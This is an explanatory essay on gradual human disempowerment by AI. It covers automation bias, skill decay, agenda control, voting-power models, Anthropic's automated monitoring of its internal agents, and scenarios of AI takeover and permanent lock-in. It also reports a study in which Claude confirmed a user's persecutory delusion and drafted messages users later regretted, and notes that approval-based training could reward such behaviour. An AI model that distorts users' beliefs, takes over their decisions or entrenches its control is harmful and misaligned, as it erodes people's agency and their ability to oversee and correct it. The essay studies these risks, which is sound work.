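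Mistakes are also easier to miss when they are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. If the loan officer behaves like these volunteers, cutting the software's mistakes from one application in ten to one in a hundred will make her miss almost twice as large a share of them. The bank would still be better off, because the mistakes she missed would fall from 16 in every thousand applications to 3. But its managers would be wrong to assume that she would still catch mistakes as reliably as she had before.

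Some reviewers resist bad advice from software. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova published a study of a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scored the risk to each child and a fault made some scores wrong. They found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding the system could require a supervisor's approval. The staff also had information from the caller, whereas a loan officer who sees only the software's summary has nothing to compare it with.

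### How skill fades

The officer learned to recognise a risky loan by deciding thousands of cases herself. If she stops, she may become worse at it, and new colleagues may never learn.

A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* suggests that this can happen quickly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done *without* AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648).

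The drop may have other causes. The doctors examined different patients in the two periods, and nobody assigned examinations at random. The total number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. AI also helps while it is running. In the 44 randomised trials covered by a 2024 review, doctors found adenomas in about 45 per cent of patients examined with AI and 37 per cent of those examined without it. Patients might therefore gain overall from a tool that makes their doctors worse at working without it, as long as it is always available and keeps working.

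Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's in Charge?* that losing a skill only disempowers people if they need it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on their values. They don't count a sailor as disempowered if he has satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars. By this standard, a loan officer isn't disempowered by forgetting how to calculate compound interest by hand. It is more serious if she can no longer tell when a recommendation is wrong, because she needs that ability to oversee the software.

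Skill can also decline across a whole profession. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a community in which good decisions require both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of the particular case. People who work out a problem for themselves add to the general knowledge. If an AI system gives them good answers, they have less reason to make the effort, so general knowledge shrinks. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, moderately accurate AI can do more good than harm in this model, but very accurate AI does more harm than good because the loss of general knowledge outweighs the better advice. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, reach a similar conclusion with a model in which people forget what they don't practise, and also find a critical threshold. Both results depend on assumptions about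 how people learn. General knowledge may not shrink if experts keep making discoveries because they enjoy the work, or if AI systems add to it themselves.

### Who chooses the options

The bank might eventually send the officer only the applications the software recommends. She could still reject any of them, but she could no longer approve an applicant the software had turned down, because she would never learn that the person had applied. Political scientists call this kind of influence *agenda control*, meaning power over which options people vote on, or in what order.

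Agenda control can settle a decision even if the agenda-setter has no vote. Suppose three councillors must choose what to build on an empty site, and rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | Homes | Park | School |
| **Ben** | Park | School | Homes |
| **Carla** | School | Homes | Park |

Two of the three councillors prefer homes to a park, two prefer a park to a school, and two prefer a school to homes, so no option beats both of the others. Suppose the council's software schedules a vote between two options, after which the winner faces the third. If park and school go first, the park wins and then loses to homes. Similarly, the school wins overall if homes and park go first, and the park wins overall if school and homes go first. The option the software holds back for the final vote always wins, even though the councillors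 vote freely each time.

The councillors could resist by thinking ahead. If the first vote is between the park and the school, Ben can see that the park would win but then lose to homes, the option he likes least. He would do better to vote for the school, which would then beat homes. But software that predicted this could pick a different order of votes.

Circles like this are uncommon. If all possible rankings are equally likely, three voters ranking three options form one in 1 case out of 18. Without a circle, one option beats each of the others and wins whatever order the options are voted on. But software can keep that option from winning by leaving it off the list, and the councillors may not know that anything is missing.

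Some businesses already use AI to draw up options. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Great Power Shift* describes systems that generate and rank the choices executives consider, and claims that organisations using them get better results. The article was a collaboration with the consulting firm TCS, which is a reason to treat the claim with caution. But a machine could plausibly sometimes suggest a good option that nobody in the room had thought of. Executives can keep that benefit and still limit the machine's influence by writing their own list first.

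### Letting a chatbot decide personal matters

Some people ask a chatbot whether to leave their partner, and some let it write the message as well, though no employer requires them to. Sharma and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic or with its researchers, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to find ones that could disempower users in this way. They looked for three dangers: that the user would come to believe something false, that Claude would make moral judgements for the user, and that the user would hand over actions that ought to express their own values.

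Severe problems were rare. The most common was a risk of distorted beliefs, for instance when Claude confirmed a user's delusion of being persecuted. It appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe problems of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those on software development.

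These figures describe *potential* disempowerment, since conversations rarely show what the user did next. In about one conversation in 5,600, though, users had acted in ways that seemed to go against their own values, and some regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted. In about one in 2,100, users had adopted distorted beliefs. The true rates may be higher, because people who regret following advice don't always come back to say so.

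In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. A company that trains its model to win approval could therefore teach it to take over more of people's decisions. But the ratings might equally show that some people want to defer to someone else, and Sharma and colleagues don't regard deference as harmful in itself. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though that may partly reflect a change in which users left ratings.

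The study used Claude to classify the conversations. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels. The study also covers only one chatbot, and it can't show how often people let software decide at work.

### Counting who can still decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026), who work at the American research organisation RAND, propose a way to measure how much power to decide people still have. They build on social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. Their central idea is the *decisive coalition*, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would make it no longer decisive.

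On a five-person board that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition. There are ten ways to choose three people out of five, so the board has ten minimal coalitions. The table shows what happens if the board loses two seats or gives some of its votes to an AI system.

| Board | Minimal coalitions | Coalitions with only people | Fewest members needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 10 | 3 |
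| Three people | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Three people, one AI with two votes | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Two people, one AI with three votes | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An AI with two votes needs only one of the three people to agree with it, which gives three minimal coalitions, and the fourth is all three people together. The AI holds 40 per cent of the votes but has more than 40 per cent of the influence. If the other members are equally likely to vote yes or no, the AI's vote changes the result in six cases out of eight, while each person's vote changes it in two. On the original board, each person's vote changed the result in six cases out of sixteen. An AI with three votes decides everything alone.

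Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also describe three ways AI can reduce human agency. People may lose their place in the decision (*human disenfranchisement*), like the two members whose seats the board abolished. AI systems may gain decision-making power of their own (*AI enfranchisement*), or they may control the agenda, as the council's software did. The process ends when a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The board reaches that point when the AI gets its third vote, but in a whole society the same coalition would have to control every decision, from budgets to wars.

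The size and membership of coalitions matter as well as their number. A board that requires unanimity also has only one minimal coalition, but it includes all five people, and each of them has a veto. It also matters whether AI systems vote independently, not just how many there are. If two different systems have one vote each on a board with three people, there are still ten minimal coalitions, one of them all human. But if both systems run on the same model and always agree, they have the power of a single AI with two votes.

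A bigger difficulty is that formal votes may not reveal who decides. If all five board members approve whatever the software recommends, the board still has ten minimal coalitions, all made up of humans. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. He expects the final stage to be hard to reverse because the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly. The last two obstacles could arise even if the AI systems did not resist people.

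### What Anthropic's 26 per cent measures

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is level 4 on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that starts at 0 and reaches full autonomy at level 5. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area Anthropic measured.

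The figure shows that people at one company hand over much larger pieces of work than they did half a year earlier, but not that Claude makes 26 per cent of the company's decisions. Suppose people lead 100 research tasks, and the company then has Claude lead 35 extra experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. Claude now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26 per cent, but people still lead as many as before. The figure would also be 26 per cent if Claude's tasks included choosing what to study next and the supervisors agreed every time. To find out who decides, one would need to know who chose the tasks, who could stop them and how often supervisors changed the result.

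Anthropic compiled the figure itself from internal messages and documents. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate work done by AI is risky.

The same announcement includes figures on how the company supervises its AI agents. About 30,000 of them were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An automated monitor checked their actions in advance and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or roughly 21,000 in the month. A second automated system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of these reached a person. These are not the only cases people review, since employees also see the results of the tasks they give to agents.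 But software checks most individual actions, and people have to trust it to pick out the right cases.

### When handing over decisions improves them

Delegation can give people better results and more time for difficult cases. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 80,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI sorted the scans by risk. One radiologist then read most of them, two read the riskiest, and radiologists still made the final decisions. In 2023 the researchers reported that AI-supported screening detected 244 cancers, compared with 203 in the other group, and required 44 per cent fewer readings by radiologists.

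Software may also judge more accurately than the person it replaces. In a 2018 study of bail decisions in New York, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could reduce the number of defendants who missed court by about a quarter without jailing more people. This was a simulation, and judges may care about things the algorithm did not consider, such as whether a defendant has children at home. But when a tired judge jails a defendant unnecessarily, the defendant doesn't benefit from a human having made the decision.

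Having a person work with an accurate machine can make decisions worse. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Most of these experiments were short, so they could not measure the value of having someone who can take over when the machine fails.

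AI also still does some jobs worse than people. A November 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reports that Epoch tested six models, including two of the most capable, on its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. An organisation therefore has to decide task by task whether to rely on AI or a person. If the loan software is more accurate than the officer on ordinary applications, the bank might let it handle those alone and give her ten minutes again for each unusual one, so that she makes more of the decisions herself even though she signs fewer approvals.

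### Keeping people involved

Moon and Boudreaux recommend a minimum level of human participation in important areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. On the board with three people and an AI with two votes, a rule could require at least two people to support any proposal. The AI could no longer pass a proposal with only one person's help. Its vote would change the result in three of the eight ways the other members could vote, as often as each person's would. It could still block a proposal with one person's help, so the rule protects people better against new measures than against inaction.

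A rule like this guarantees that people are present, but they may still approve everything. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require of them. The policies can also make a faulty algorithm seem safe and let its makers blame the person who approved its output. Green proposes that an agency first show that using the algorithm is appropriate and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. A democratic process would then decide whether to allow it. This delays useful systems, and a small trial may not predict how staff will behave after years of routine.

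Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If the loan officer overrides 1 per cent of recommendations, the software may be excellent or she may have stopped reading. If separate checks show that the software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, she is catching at most a fifth of its mistakes. A high rate is no better if she mostly overrides recommendations that were right. The bank could measure her attention directly by adding a few fake applications with known mistakes. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. In laboratory experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed fewer rare targets after short sessions with many targets and immediate feedback. The tests take up reviewers' time, though, and the bank has to remove the fake applications before anyone receives a loan.

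Another remedy is to *decide before seeing the machine's answer*. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that measures like this reduced people's tendency to follow wrong advice more than explanations of the advice did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most. Boudreaux voluntarily sets out his own ideas before he asks an AI model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. He also feels that AI has increased his agency in many ways, since he can now build simulations and apps he could not make before.

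*Practice without the machine* can preserve skills, but it has to cover the right ones. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014. The pilots could mostly still fly by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with tasks that required thought, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument, especially if their minds tended to wander while the automation was flying. A loan officer would therefore need to work through whole applications unaided. One such day a week would cover only 48 applications at her old pace, and the bank would have to pay to get the rest of that day's work done some other way. There is not yet good evidence on how much practice would prevent the kind of decline the Polish doctors may have suffered.

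Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to test whether they could return decisions to people if they had to. The bank could switch off the software for a day and see how many applications its officers decided, and how many of those decisions held up when colleagues checked them. If the officers did poorly, the managers would know which staff and skills to restore while they still had people who could teach those skills.

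## How losses in one area spread, and what can halt or reverse them

People often use their influence in one part of society to make up for losing it in another. If a bank's loan officers stop checking its lending software, a customer wrongly refused a loan can complain to a regulator. If the regulator does nothing, voters can elect a government that promises to reform it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such remedies would still work if AI reduced people's influence over the economy, the state and culture at the same time.

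### How one loss leads to another

Institutions influence one another in ways that can correct harm or spread it. In 1847 the British Parliament limited the working day of women and young people in textile factories to ten hours, over the objections of many factory owners. But companies influence governments too. A company that replaces its workers with machines has more profit to spend on lobbying, and the laws it obtains may make it cheaper to replace more workers. It can also pay for advertising that makes the change seem inevitable.

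When people use one institution to correct another, they come to rely more on the first. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of citizens who lose their jobs to machines and then live on payments from the state. The payments let people buy what they need, but they shift the burden from the economy to politics. Someone who used to depend partly on an employer and partly on the government now depends entirely on the government. If it cuts the payments, they have no work to withhold in protest.

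People without any income would have even less influence over politics, so this isn't an argument against the payments. But a country that introduces them has more reason to protect its elections and courts.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the same incentives affect all three areas. Voters can use a healthy government to restrain companies that have handed too much to software, but this will be harder if the same pressures to save money and keep up with rivals have led officials to hand over their own decisions.

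### A model of two losses

These claims concern the direction of the effects, but how far losses spread depends on their size. A small model can illustrate this, although nobody has measured the numbers in it. Let x be people's loss of influence over the economy and y their loss of influence over the state. Zero means no loss, and the scale is otherwise arbitrary. Each year, the losses change at these rates:

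dx/dt = −x + by + 0.1

dy/dt = −y + bx + 0.1

The first term is self-correction, such as workers organising or voters replacing a government. By itself, it would remove about 63 per cent of a loss within a year. The second term is the spillover from the other area, with strength b. The 0.1 is a constant push from new automation. The losses stop changing when correction balances the other two terms, at x = y = 0.1/(1 − b).

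| Strength of spillover (b) | Steady loss in each area | Years to recover halfway from a shock to both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 6.9 |
| 1 or more | None; losses keep growing | Never |

The push from automation is the same in every row, so stronger spillover alone raises the steady loss from 0.2 to 1.0. Once b reaches 1, the losses grow until something outside the model stops them. If the push from automation ended, existing losses would fade to nothing with b below 1 but keep growing with b above 1.

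Weaker correction has the same effect as stronger spillover. If b stays at 0.5 but the rate of correction falls from 1 to 0.6, the steady loss again rises to 1.0. Someone could therefore accept everything Kulveit and colleagues say about how losses spread and still expect the losses to stay small, if they think people will correct them quickly.

Weakening the spillover in one direction may also be enough. If b is 1.2 in both directions, losses grow without limit. Suppose a country restricts political donations and lobbying, which cuts the spillover from the economy to the state to 0.5 while the other stays at 1.2. Losses then settle at 0.55 in the economy and about 0.38 in the state.

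### Resistance and uneven adoption

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that theories of gradual disempowerment leave out most of what would correct it. In Jedlička's view, they include feedback that makes losses worse but none that limits them, and they treat people as onlookers. He expects people to form opinions about how AI affects them and then organise. People who depend on AI companies for their living might defend the new order, while those who had lost jobs or freedom might form a movement against it.

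Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He admits their direct impact was often short-lived. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Hollywood's screenwriters had more success in 2023, when they went on strike for nearly five months and won rules that bar studios from requiring them to use AI, though the studios could not yet replace them. He points out that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may help them to organise.

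People may also react to what they expect AI to do. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. A widely believed prediction that people will lose control could instead lead them to prevent it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect the development of AI. The employees who called for a way to pace AI research in 2026 were reacting to such a forecast, though a six-week delay at one company falls far short of redirecting AI development.

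He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, because countries are adopting AI under very different institutions. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger worker protections than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of companies and public debate. A country that adopted AI slowly could show others what they had given up, but it might not be free to stay slow. Japan tightly restricted foreign trade for more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853 and forced it to open its ports.

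Jedlička overstates how much the theory leaves out. The argument about shifting burdens is about what happens when people try to correct a loss, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt, although they expect automated security forces to suppress it. His claim that they give conflict little attention is better supported. He concedes that disempowerment might continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that past societies' recovery from disruptive technologies doesn't guarantee that the next society will recover.

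### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to expect correction to keep up. They argue that AI will change society only as fast as organisations learn to use it, and that organisations learn much more slowly than researchers can improve the technology. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s but gained little until their owners had rearranged whole buildings around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

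Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can keep control of a machine without approving its every action. Engineers can limit what a system can do, monitor it for unusual behaviour and cut it off automatically. Both writers expect such tasks to make up a growing share of human work. They also don't think competition always rewards carelessness. Uber and Cruise both gave up developing driverless taxis after serious accidents, while the more cautious Waymo expanded.

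In the model, slow adoption means a smaller push. When b is 0.5, reducing the push from 0.1 to 0.02 reduces the steady loss from 0.2 to 0.04. But if b is above 1, a smaller push only delays the growth of losses. Slow adoption therefore helps most if people use the time to strengthen correction.

Adoption can also be slow on average but fast in places that matter, as with Robodebt's notices and Claude's share of Anthropic's research. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their argument has limits. In a 2025 joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, who had forecast very rapid progress, they agreed that an AI able to do everything human experts can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon.

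### Whether honest AI advisers would warn people in time

Some AI safety researchers think people would avoid gradual disempowerment by asking AI about it. Suppose developers learn to build systems that reliably serve their users. Before a company's directors let software run the company, they could ask an AI system whether they would eventually lose their power as a result. If the answer was yes, they would choose something else. They wouldn't need public spirit to do this, because directors, shareholders and ministers all want to keep their own power. Carl Shulman made a similar objection to Christiano's scenario.

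But people can know about a danger and still be unable to avoid it alone. Scientists have warned governments about climate change for decades, and each of the two lenders could understand that both would be better off keeping human review. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued in an interview with Rob Wiblin that competition could produce a race to the bottom even if everybody's personal AI served them perfectly.

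If one of two equally large companies lets AI run everything and the other keeps people in charge, the automated company may eventually dominate, even though its owners also wanted to stay in control. How quickly this happens depends on how much human control slows growth. If the automated company grows by 10 per cent a year and the human-run company by 9 per cent, the human-run company will still make up 43 per cent of their combined size after thirty years. If human control halves its growth to 5 per cent, that share will be only 20 per cent. Good advisers could narrow the gap by finding ways to keep people in charge that slow growth less.

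Advisers might also increase inequality. In a discussion of *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter pointed out that rich people could afford more and faster AI systems, and that reckless people would gain an advantage by supervising theirs less. Another replied that advisers could still do more good than the essay allowed, for example by helping people with similar interests find one another and negotiate, which is difficult for large groups today. Much depends on whom the adviser serves, since one that a government controls might explain that citizens are losing influence but refuse to help them organise a protest.

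Critics also question who would lose power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one critic guesses that if developers solved the problem of making AI serve its users, the disempowerment of *all* humans would be a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that didn't serve them. The reasoning behind this guess is plausible, since somebody would own the machines and want to keep control of them, but everyone else could still lose power.

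### Sudden collapse and smooth decline

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh also expects AI to cause harm gradually, but she thinks the process would end in a crisis. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), she contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by machines, with an "accumulative" one. In her main scenario, as Jedlička summarises it, manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights build up and reinforce one another. Society could survive any one of them, but together they weaken it until it can no longer absorb a shock, and a chain of failures then leads to irreversible collapse.

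In Kulveit and colleagues' account, by contrast, companies and governments could work well throughout. The warning signs would therefore differ. If Kasirzadeh is right, people should see more fraud, more cyberattacks and slower recovery from each, whereas such problems might even become rarer if Kulveit and colleagues are right.

The remedies differ as well. Better security and fraud prevention would reduce the danger Kasirzadeh describes, because a society with fewer weaknesses could withstand a larger shock. Automating the police and the tax office might also reduce that danger, but it would worsen the problem that worries Kulveit and colleagues. A society could suffer from both problems. If officials lose the skill to run a power grid by hand, the loss may go unnoticed for years, until a cyberattack makes the skill necessary.

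### When a loss becomes irreversible

The length of a loss is a poor guide to whether people can reverse it. Poles lost control of their state for 123 years after Russia, Prussia and Austria divided what was left of Poland in 1795. They regained independence in 1918 because they had kept their language and political movements, and because the three empires had collapsed.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence over civilisation together with the permanent loss of any realistic way to restore it. The paper distinguishes people's current influence from the probability that they will avoid losing it permanently. On a scale from 0 to 1, people in one country might have influence of only 0.2 but a 90 per cent chance of avoiding permanent loss, because they have a strong opposition movement. People in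 another might have influence of 0.6 but only a 40 per cent chance, because they are letting their courts and skills decay. The people in the second country have more influence today but are in more danger of losing it permanently. Neither number could prove that a loss was permanent, because that would require explaining why no realistic way to restore influence remained.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes governments in which AI systems allocate resources to whatever attracts most attention, while officials come to see human deliberation as a wasteful delay and remove it. It claims that disempowerment becomes irreversible once people can no longer contest decisions. This claim is too strong if contesting a decision means using an official procedure. In 1989, East Germans could not remove their government through a fair election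 or an independent court, but they could march, and soldiers could refuse to shoot.

Losing such informal routes would matter more. Dictatorships have often ended because the dictator died, the ruling group split or foreign powers defeated the regime. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could prevent several of these endings. Software does not age, and engineers can store many copies of its goals and compare them to correct any that have changed. If such software ran the whole world's security forces, there might be no rival power to defeat it and no successor with different ideas. Nobody has built anything like this, and a worldwide system would be much harder to establish than a national one.

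In the two-area model, a temporary shock can do lasting damage. Suppose b is 0.5 and losses usually settle at 0.2, but once losses pass 1, people no longer have the skills or organisations to correct them properly, and the rate of correction falls from 1 to 0.4. Correction is then weaker than spillover, so losses keep growing even after the original shock ends. Two countries with the same technology and laws could end up very differently if a crisis pushed one of them past the threshold. Outside help could still bring that country back by restoring its capacity to correct losses or by reducing the spillover, but if every country had passed the threshold, none could provide that help.

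### What a panel of experts expected

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries how likely such harms are. The survey ran from September to November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer anonymously, see a summary of the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. 214 people completed all three rounds.

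The study covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only those they claimed to know about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points between five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or a worldwide collapse of democracy. Experts did this once assuming that governments and companies carried on as they were, and again assuming that they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

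One of the risks was *competitive dynamics*, a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems. On average, experts gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if nothing changed, and 7 per cent with pragmatic measures. Another was *loss of human agency and autonomy*, which covers people delegating important decisions to AI and feeling disempowered as a result. With pragmatic measures, this risk averaged between 5 and 10 per cent. Every risk in the study averaged at least 5 per cent with these measures, and five stayed above 10 per cent.

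As Saeri and colleagues stress, these averages summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies. Measuring a frequency of 16.6 per cent would require watching many comparable five-year periods and counting the catastrophes. An average can also hide disagreement. If nine experts say 5 per cent and one says 90, the average is 13.5 per cent, which none of them believes. The study gives a range of 12.0 to 21.6 per cent around the figure for competition, but this only reflects how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, who could all be wrong in the same direction.

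The experts surveyed may have been too pessimistic. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, although they defined catastrophe much more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths.

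However, the survey may have underestimated gradual disempowerment. Its five-year horizon is short for a slow process. Its scale of harm included deaths, money, rights and democratic norms, but had no category for people's influence over decisions in general. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have found it easier to imagine a catastrophic attack than a catastrophic social change. The answers also predate the attack on Hugging Face and the pledges to slow down in 2026.

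The panel's experts thought AI developers and governments had the greatest responsibility for reducing the risks. Saeri and colleagues warn that both could weaken together, because competition puts developers that take precautions at a disadvantage and also gives them a reason to lobby for weaker regulation. If so, people could not count on either to make up for the other's failure.

### Measuring human influence across a society

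If losses can spread before anyone notices, it would help to measure people's influence directly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much of GDP comes from AI, how much of what people read and watch is made by AI, and how much AI contributes to drafting laws. Duvenaud also mentioned a project to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Moon and Boudreaux's measures of who can settle a decision could contribute to such an index, but they apply most easily to a single board or committee.

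Influence over a national government is hard to measure. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared American public opinion on 1,779 policies proposed between 1981 and 2002 with whether those policies were adopted. Once they allowed for the views of the rich and of interest groups, the views of average citizens had almost no effect. But Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien pointed out in 2017 that the middle class and the rich had agreed on about 90 per cent of the proposals. When they disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more often than the middle class. Average citizens therefore often got what they wanted, but it is hard to tell whether they had any influence or merely wanted the same things as more powerful people. It would be just as hard to tell whether people had any influence over an AI system that usually gave them what they asked for.

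A single index would also hide important differences. Suppose people's influence over the economy, the state and culture scores 80, 40 and 60 out of 100 in one country and 60 in each area in another. Both countries average 60, but the first may be in more danger if its people can no longer use the state to correct the other areas. Separate figures for each area would be more useful, along with evidence of how often people in one area succeed in correcting another. Governments could also aim to raise any index without improving what it is meant to measure, for example by paying people to do pointless work to keep labour's share of income high.

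*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that researchers follow the same institutions over many years to detect a decline in human authority early. The paper concerns armed forces, where the gradual loss of that authority might go unnoticed until it was complete. It also repeats Kulveit and colleagues' call to find the tipping points beyond which people could not recover their influence.

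Recovery time may be the most promising thing to record. In the model, recovering halfway from a shock takes 1.4 years when b is 0.5 and 6.9 years when it is 0.9, so slower recovery is a warning that losses are close to running out of control. In 2012 Annelies Veraart and colleagues reported the same pattern in a population of cyanobacteria, which recovered more and more slowly from small disturbances as it approached collapse. Governments could record how long it takes to correct a serious fault after the first credible warning, which for Robodebt was about five years from the lawyers' advice in 2014. Such faults are rare and differ from one another, so a trend might take decades to appear. Smaller errors, such as wrongly refused benefits, happen every day, and a government could compare from year to year how long people wait to have them corrected.

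## Whether control is worth having for its own sake

When people lose control of a system, they usually lose other things too. Under Robodebt, people received demands for money they did not owe, and workers whom machines can replace may lose their wages. To judge whether losing control is bad in itself, one has to imagine a case in which everything else stays the same.

Suppose a woman called Irena opens a bakery, brings up two children and serves on the town council. A machine she never learns about watches over her throughout and could overrule any of her choices. In one version, the machine sometimes intervenes, for instance by sending customers when the bakery is about to fail. In another, it never does, because her own choices turn out well. In both versions, her bread, her children and her feelings are the same as they would be without the machine.

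Anyone who thinks the guardian makes Irena's life worse must believe control has *final value*, or value for its own sake. Those who think her life is just as good with the guardian can still believe control has *instrumental value*, or value as a means to something else.

### What control is useful for

Control lets people correct mistakes and leave bad arrangements. Its value depends on how far they can trust whoever decides for them. In a hypothetical town, a machine runs the hospital. If the machine serves the town, it does 10 units more good each year than human managers would. If it doesn't, it does 50 units of harm, but a town that has kept the power to take the hospital back can limit the harm to 5. Keeping that power requires staff and training, which reduces the total good by 2 units a year. The table shows the average result.

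| Chance that the machine serves the town | Town can't take the hospital back | Town can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −2.0 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 99% | 9.4 | 7.9 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 8.0 |

The power is worth keeping if the chance of a bad machine is above about 4.4 per cent. A town that cared only about results, and was sure the machine was good, should give the power up. But people are rarely that sure, and even then they can be wrong.

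People can also use control badly. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem*, repeats Roman Yampolskiy's example of a self-driving car that obeys every spoken order. If a passenger tells it to stop in the middle of a motorway, it stops and may cause a crash. If the townspeople were likely to take back a good hospital in a panic, the results in the last column would be lower.

Sometimes a choice matters because of who makes it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the example in *The Significance of Choice* (1988) of a man who wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself. He may want this even if a friend would choose something she would like more, because the choice expresses what he feels for her.

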